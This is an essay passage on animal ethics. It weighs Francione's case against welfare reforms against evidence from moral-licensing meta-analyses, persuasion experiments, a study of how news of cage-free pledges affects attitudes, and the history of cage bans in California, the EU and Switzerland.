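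In *Commentary #22*, which introduces his 2011 discussion with Garner, Francione asks what Garner would say about a cow that lives happily in someone's back garden until the owner kills it instantly with one bullet. If animals have a right only against "unacceptable" suffering, Francione thinks Garner is defending the old welfare position under a new name. A right against all suffering would rule out every use of animals, because every use causes some distress, and Francione thinks campaigning for reform would then be inconsistent.

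That last step doesn't follow, because human rights groups press dictators to treat prisoners better without accepting that dictators should hold them. Bruce Friedrich, an animal advocate, made this comparison in a debate with Francione, who answered that human rights groups don't give dictators awards. The philosopher Jean Kazez (2013), in *Francione vs Friedrich*, points out that this reply shows at most that animal groups shouldn't praise companies for small improvements. They can still campaign for the improvements.

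Garner himself thinks people treat duties outside justice as a kind of charity, so a campaign asking only for "some consideration" might leave hens dependent on goodwill. Berkey doubts this. Many people believe justice stops at national borders but still think they have strong duties to foreigners, and he knows of no evidence that they act on those duties any less.

### What each side has to show

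Francione's argument depends on the predictions that reforms will reassure people, that reassured people will then eat more animals or resist further change, and that the resulting harm will exceed the benefit to the animals the reforms cover. His case for vegan education as the alternative also depends on it achieving more with the same money.

A small reform can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to larger ones, though people who defend reform as a route to abolition need it to. In *Should Humane Farm Reform Be Opposed* (2009), Kazez considers California's Proposition 2, a 2008 measure against tight confinement. She thinks people should have voted for it even if animals are persons and the measure slowed progress towards a vegan world, because people must secure what they can for animals.

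The figures for hens suggest how much harm a reform would have to do before it backfired. Using the earlier estimate's assumptions about how levels of pain compare, moving a hen from a cage to an aviary removes about 61 percent of her pain. People would have to eat around two and a half times as many eggs for the total pain to return to its old level. If egg farming would otherwise end in 50 years, the reform would have to delay its end by more than 75 years to cause more pain than it prevented.

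Francione could reply that pain is not all that matters, because each year of delay also means that people breed, use and kill another generation of hens, and a bigger shed doesn't compensate for that. On his view even a short delay might be too long, whereas someone mainly concerned with suffering would need evidence of a very large backlash before opposing the reform.

Some reforms would fail even the much easier test of whether they help animals at all. The philosopher David Sztybel accepts animal rights as the long-term aim, but asks which of the laws available now is best for animals. He separates laws that reduce suffering from cosmetic ones that do nothing for animals or make things worse. If a cosmetic law eases people's consciences even slightly, it does harm with no benefit to offset it.

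### Does one good deed excuse a bad one?

Psychologists call it moral licensing when a shopper buys cage-free eggs and then feels entitled to order veal. They usually report the size of such an effect as *d* or the similar measure *g*, both of which express the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues, cited in Donnelly's *Moral Licensing* (2024), combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average moral licensing effect of 0.31. This average is misleading because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for this in two ways, one of which reduced the effect to −0.05, which is close to nothing, and the other to 0.18. The true effect may lie between these two figures.

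The effect also seems to depend on the kind of behaviour that follows. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 participants and found that a good deed reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards. Most people who eat meat don't regard doing so as bad behaviour, so it is hard to predict what the shopper will do.

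Having an audience may matter more. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, reports an effect of 0.51 when other people were watching and −0.01 when nobody was. A shopper choosing eggs alone should therefore feel little licence to do worse. A supermarket chain that announces a cage-free pledge to reporters might feel more, though the evidence for licensing comes mainly from individuals.

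Reformers have more reason to worry about how little minimum consideration requires of people. Donnelly lists a 2012 study by Gneezy and colleagues in which good deeds that cost people nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led people to keep behaving well. Minimum consideration requires only small concessions, so it carries the greater risk of licensing. A 2014 study by Susewind and Hoelzl found licensing when people thought of a good deed as progress towards a moral goal, and consistency when they thought of it as a commitment. Campaigners might therefore do better to present a cage ban as a commitment to hens than as a victory. Donnelly warns, however, that psychologists don't understand well when each effect occurs.

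### Do small requests lead to larger ones?

The best-known evidence for momentum comes from a 1966 paper by the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. They asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those asked two weeks before to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Each group contained only about two dozen people, and later reviews found much smaller effects on average.

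Starting with a large request can work too. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo, and 17 percent agreed. Other students were first asked to volunteer weekly for two years. They all refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip. By the same logic, Francione's demand for a vegan world could make a cage ban look reasonable and so make it easier to win. However, neither experiment involved animals or laws, and a voter who has lived with a cage ban for ten years is in a very different position from a householder with a new sign.

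### How news of reform affects people

*The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (2022) describes a more direct test. The researchers randomly assigned 1,520 American adults to read about companies' cage-free pledges, hens in battery cages, or traffic jams, then asked them about animal farming, including whether they would support banning it. The table shows the effect (*d*) of each article about hens on the answers, compared with the article about traffic.

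| Outcome | Article on cage-free pledges | Article on battery cages |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to animal farming | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.17 |
| Support for further welfare reforms | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Neither article significantly changed how much meat, milk or eggs people planned to eat. But reading about pledges made people slightly more optimistic that factory farming would end, and people who were more optimistic tended to oppose factory farming more.

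The researchers also tested Francione's explanation. If he is right, people who read about pledges should have been more confident that farmed animals are well treated than people who read about traffic. They were less confident, presumably because people who read about a reform also learn what was wrong. Compared with the article on battery cages, the article on pledges may have strengthened the belief that animals exist to serve human needs, but the effect was tiny and could have been due to chance.

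This is evidence against immediate, widespread complacency, but participants answered just after reading one article. Years of seeing "cage-free" on cartons could affect them differently. In a 2017 survey, 75 percent of American adults said the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, although most came from industrial farms. Complacency is clearly widespread, but nobody has shown whether reforms caused it.

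Earlier studies mostly support the reformers. Jayson Lusk examined supermarket egg sales in San Francisco and Oakland around the vote on Proposition 2, and found that media coverage probably raised demand for cage-free and organic eggs and lowered demand for other eggs. Using data from 1982 to 2008, Tonsor and Olynk found that Americans ate less meat when the media covered farm animal welfare more. Those data can't rule out other causes, and coverage of animal welfare includes exposés as well as reforms. Espinosa and Treich compared welfare and abolitionist messages, and found that both weakened people's justifications for eating meat.

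Examples from outside farming support both answers. Carol and Jordan Steiker argued in 1995 that regulating the American death penalty encouraged death sentences, because the rules eased jurors' anxiety and sense of responsibility. Francione fears a similar effect. But Tankard and Paluck found that the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage made Americans think others had become more supportive, though it didn't change their own attitudes.

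### What happened after the first reforms

California voters passed Proposition 2 and, ten years later, the stricter Proposition 12, by similar margins. The EU agreed in 1999 to ban barren battery cages, and the European Commission is now preparing to ban the larger cages that replaced them. The first reform didn't prevent the second in either place. But under a leaked draft of the new EU ban, the last cages could disappear 41 years after governments agreed the first ban, and hens would still be farmed for eggs.

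Small changes in wording can also support stronger protection later. Andrew Rowan and Joyce D'Silva recount how the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, which D'Silva once led, set out to get animal sentience recognised in public policy. The EU treaty's recognition of animal sentience later helped Flanders defend its stunning rule in court.

These sequences can't show that one reform caused the next, because people in places that pass a first reform probably cared more about animals to begin with. A better test would compare states where a measure narrowly passed with states where it narrowly failed, but few votes on animals have been that close. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* draws on case studies of other movements and advises animal campaigners to reduce the risks of incremental tactics, but it says that some of its recommendations rest on weak evidence.

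People disagree about which measures count as welfare reforms and which as prohibitions. The discussion under *Lessons from the history of animal rights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists bans on fur farming in five countries, including Austria and Croatia. Francione wants this kind of abolition, though it is unclear how many of the bans followed milder rules. One commenter objects that bans on battery cages are merely welfare reforms. The post's author counts them as prohibitions, and says that Francione did too in his 1996 book *Rain Without Thunder*. If so, his case against reform applies much less to cage bans than to humane labels and awards.

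### Does the minimum commit people to more?

People who accept only the minimum may have the opposite worry. An egg farmer might agree that it's wrong to make hens suffer to save a few cents, but fear that saying so will eventually lead to her losing the farm, either because her own principles require her to give it up or because voters take it away.

Francione gives her grounds for the first fear by arguing that if animals matter morally, people must give their interests equal consideration, and that this commits everyone to being vegan. But the farmer can reject the first step, as Kagan does, by counting a hen's pain for the hen's sake but giving it less weight than a person's. Even equal consideration wouldn't settle whether everyone must be vegan. Singer accepts it and has called being a "conscientious omnivore" a "defensible ethical position".

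How much more the farmer is committed to depends on why she accepted the minimum. If a hen's pain matters to her because of how it feels, she needs a reason to ignore similar pain in a pig or a fish. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that when people insist that others respect their wish to avoid pain, they ask others to value something that comes from their animal nature rather than from their ability to reason. Korsgaard concludes that they should value it in other animals too. If the farmer also gives every insect a fixed weight, however small, she may be committed to far more than she expected because there are so many insects.

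None of this is a reason to avoid the first step. If a further duty follows from her principle, she has to accept the duty or revise the principle. Otherwise, she need not go beyond the first step.

People often fail to do what their principles require, like the meat eaters who told Gallup that animals should have the same rights as people. They can also support reforms their principles don't require, since a voter may back the next reform simply because the last one cost little. A pig farmer in Iowa has reason to fear this, because he had no vote on Proposition 12 but can no longer sell pork in California unless his farm meets the law's standards.

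Voters can also accept a weaker protection and then reject a stronger one. Switzerland banned battery cages decades ago, but its voters refused to abolish factory farming in 2022. Francione and the farmers can't both be right about the same voters. Farmers have less to fear from the next vote if a cage ban satisfies voters, but Francione has less reason to oppose the ban if it makes them want more.
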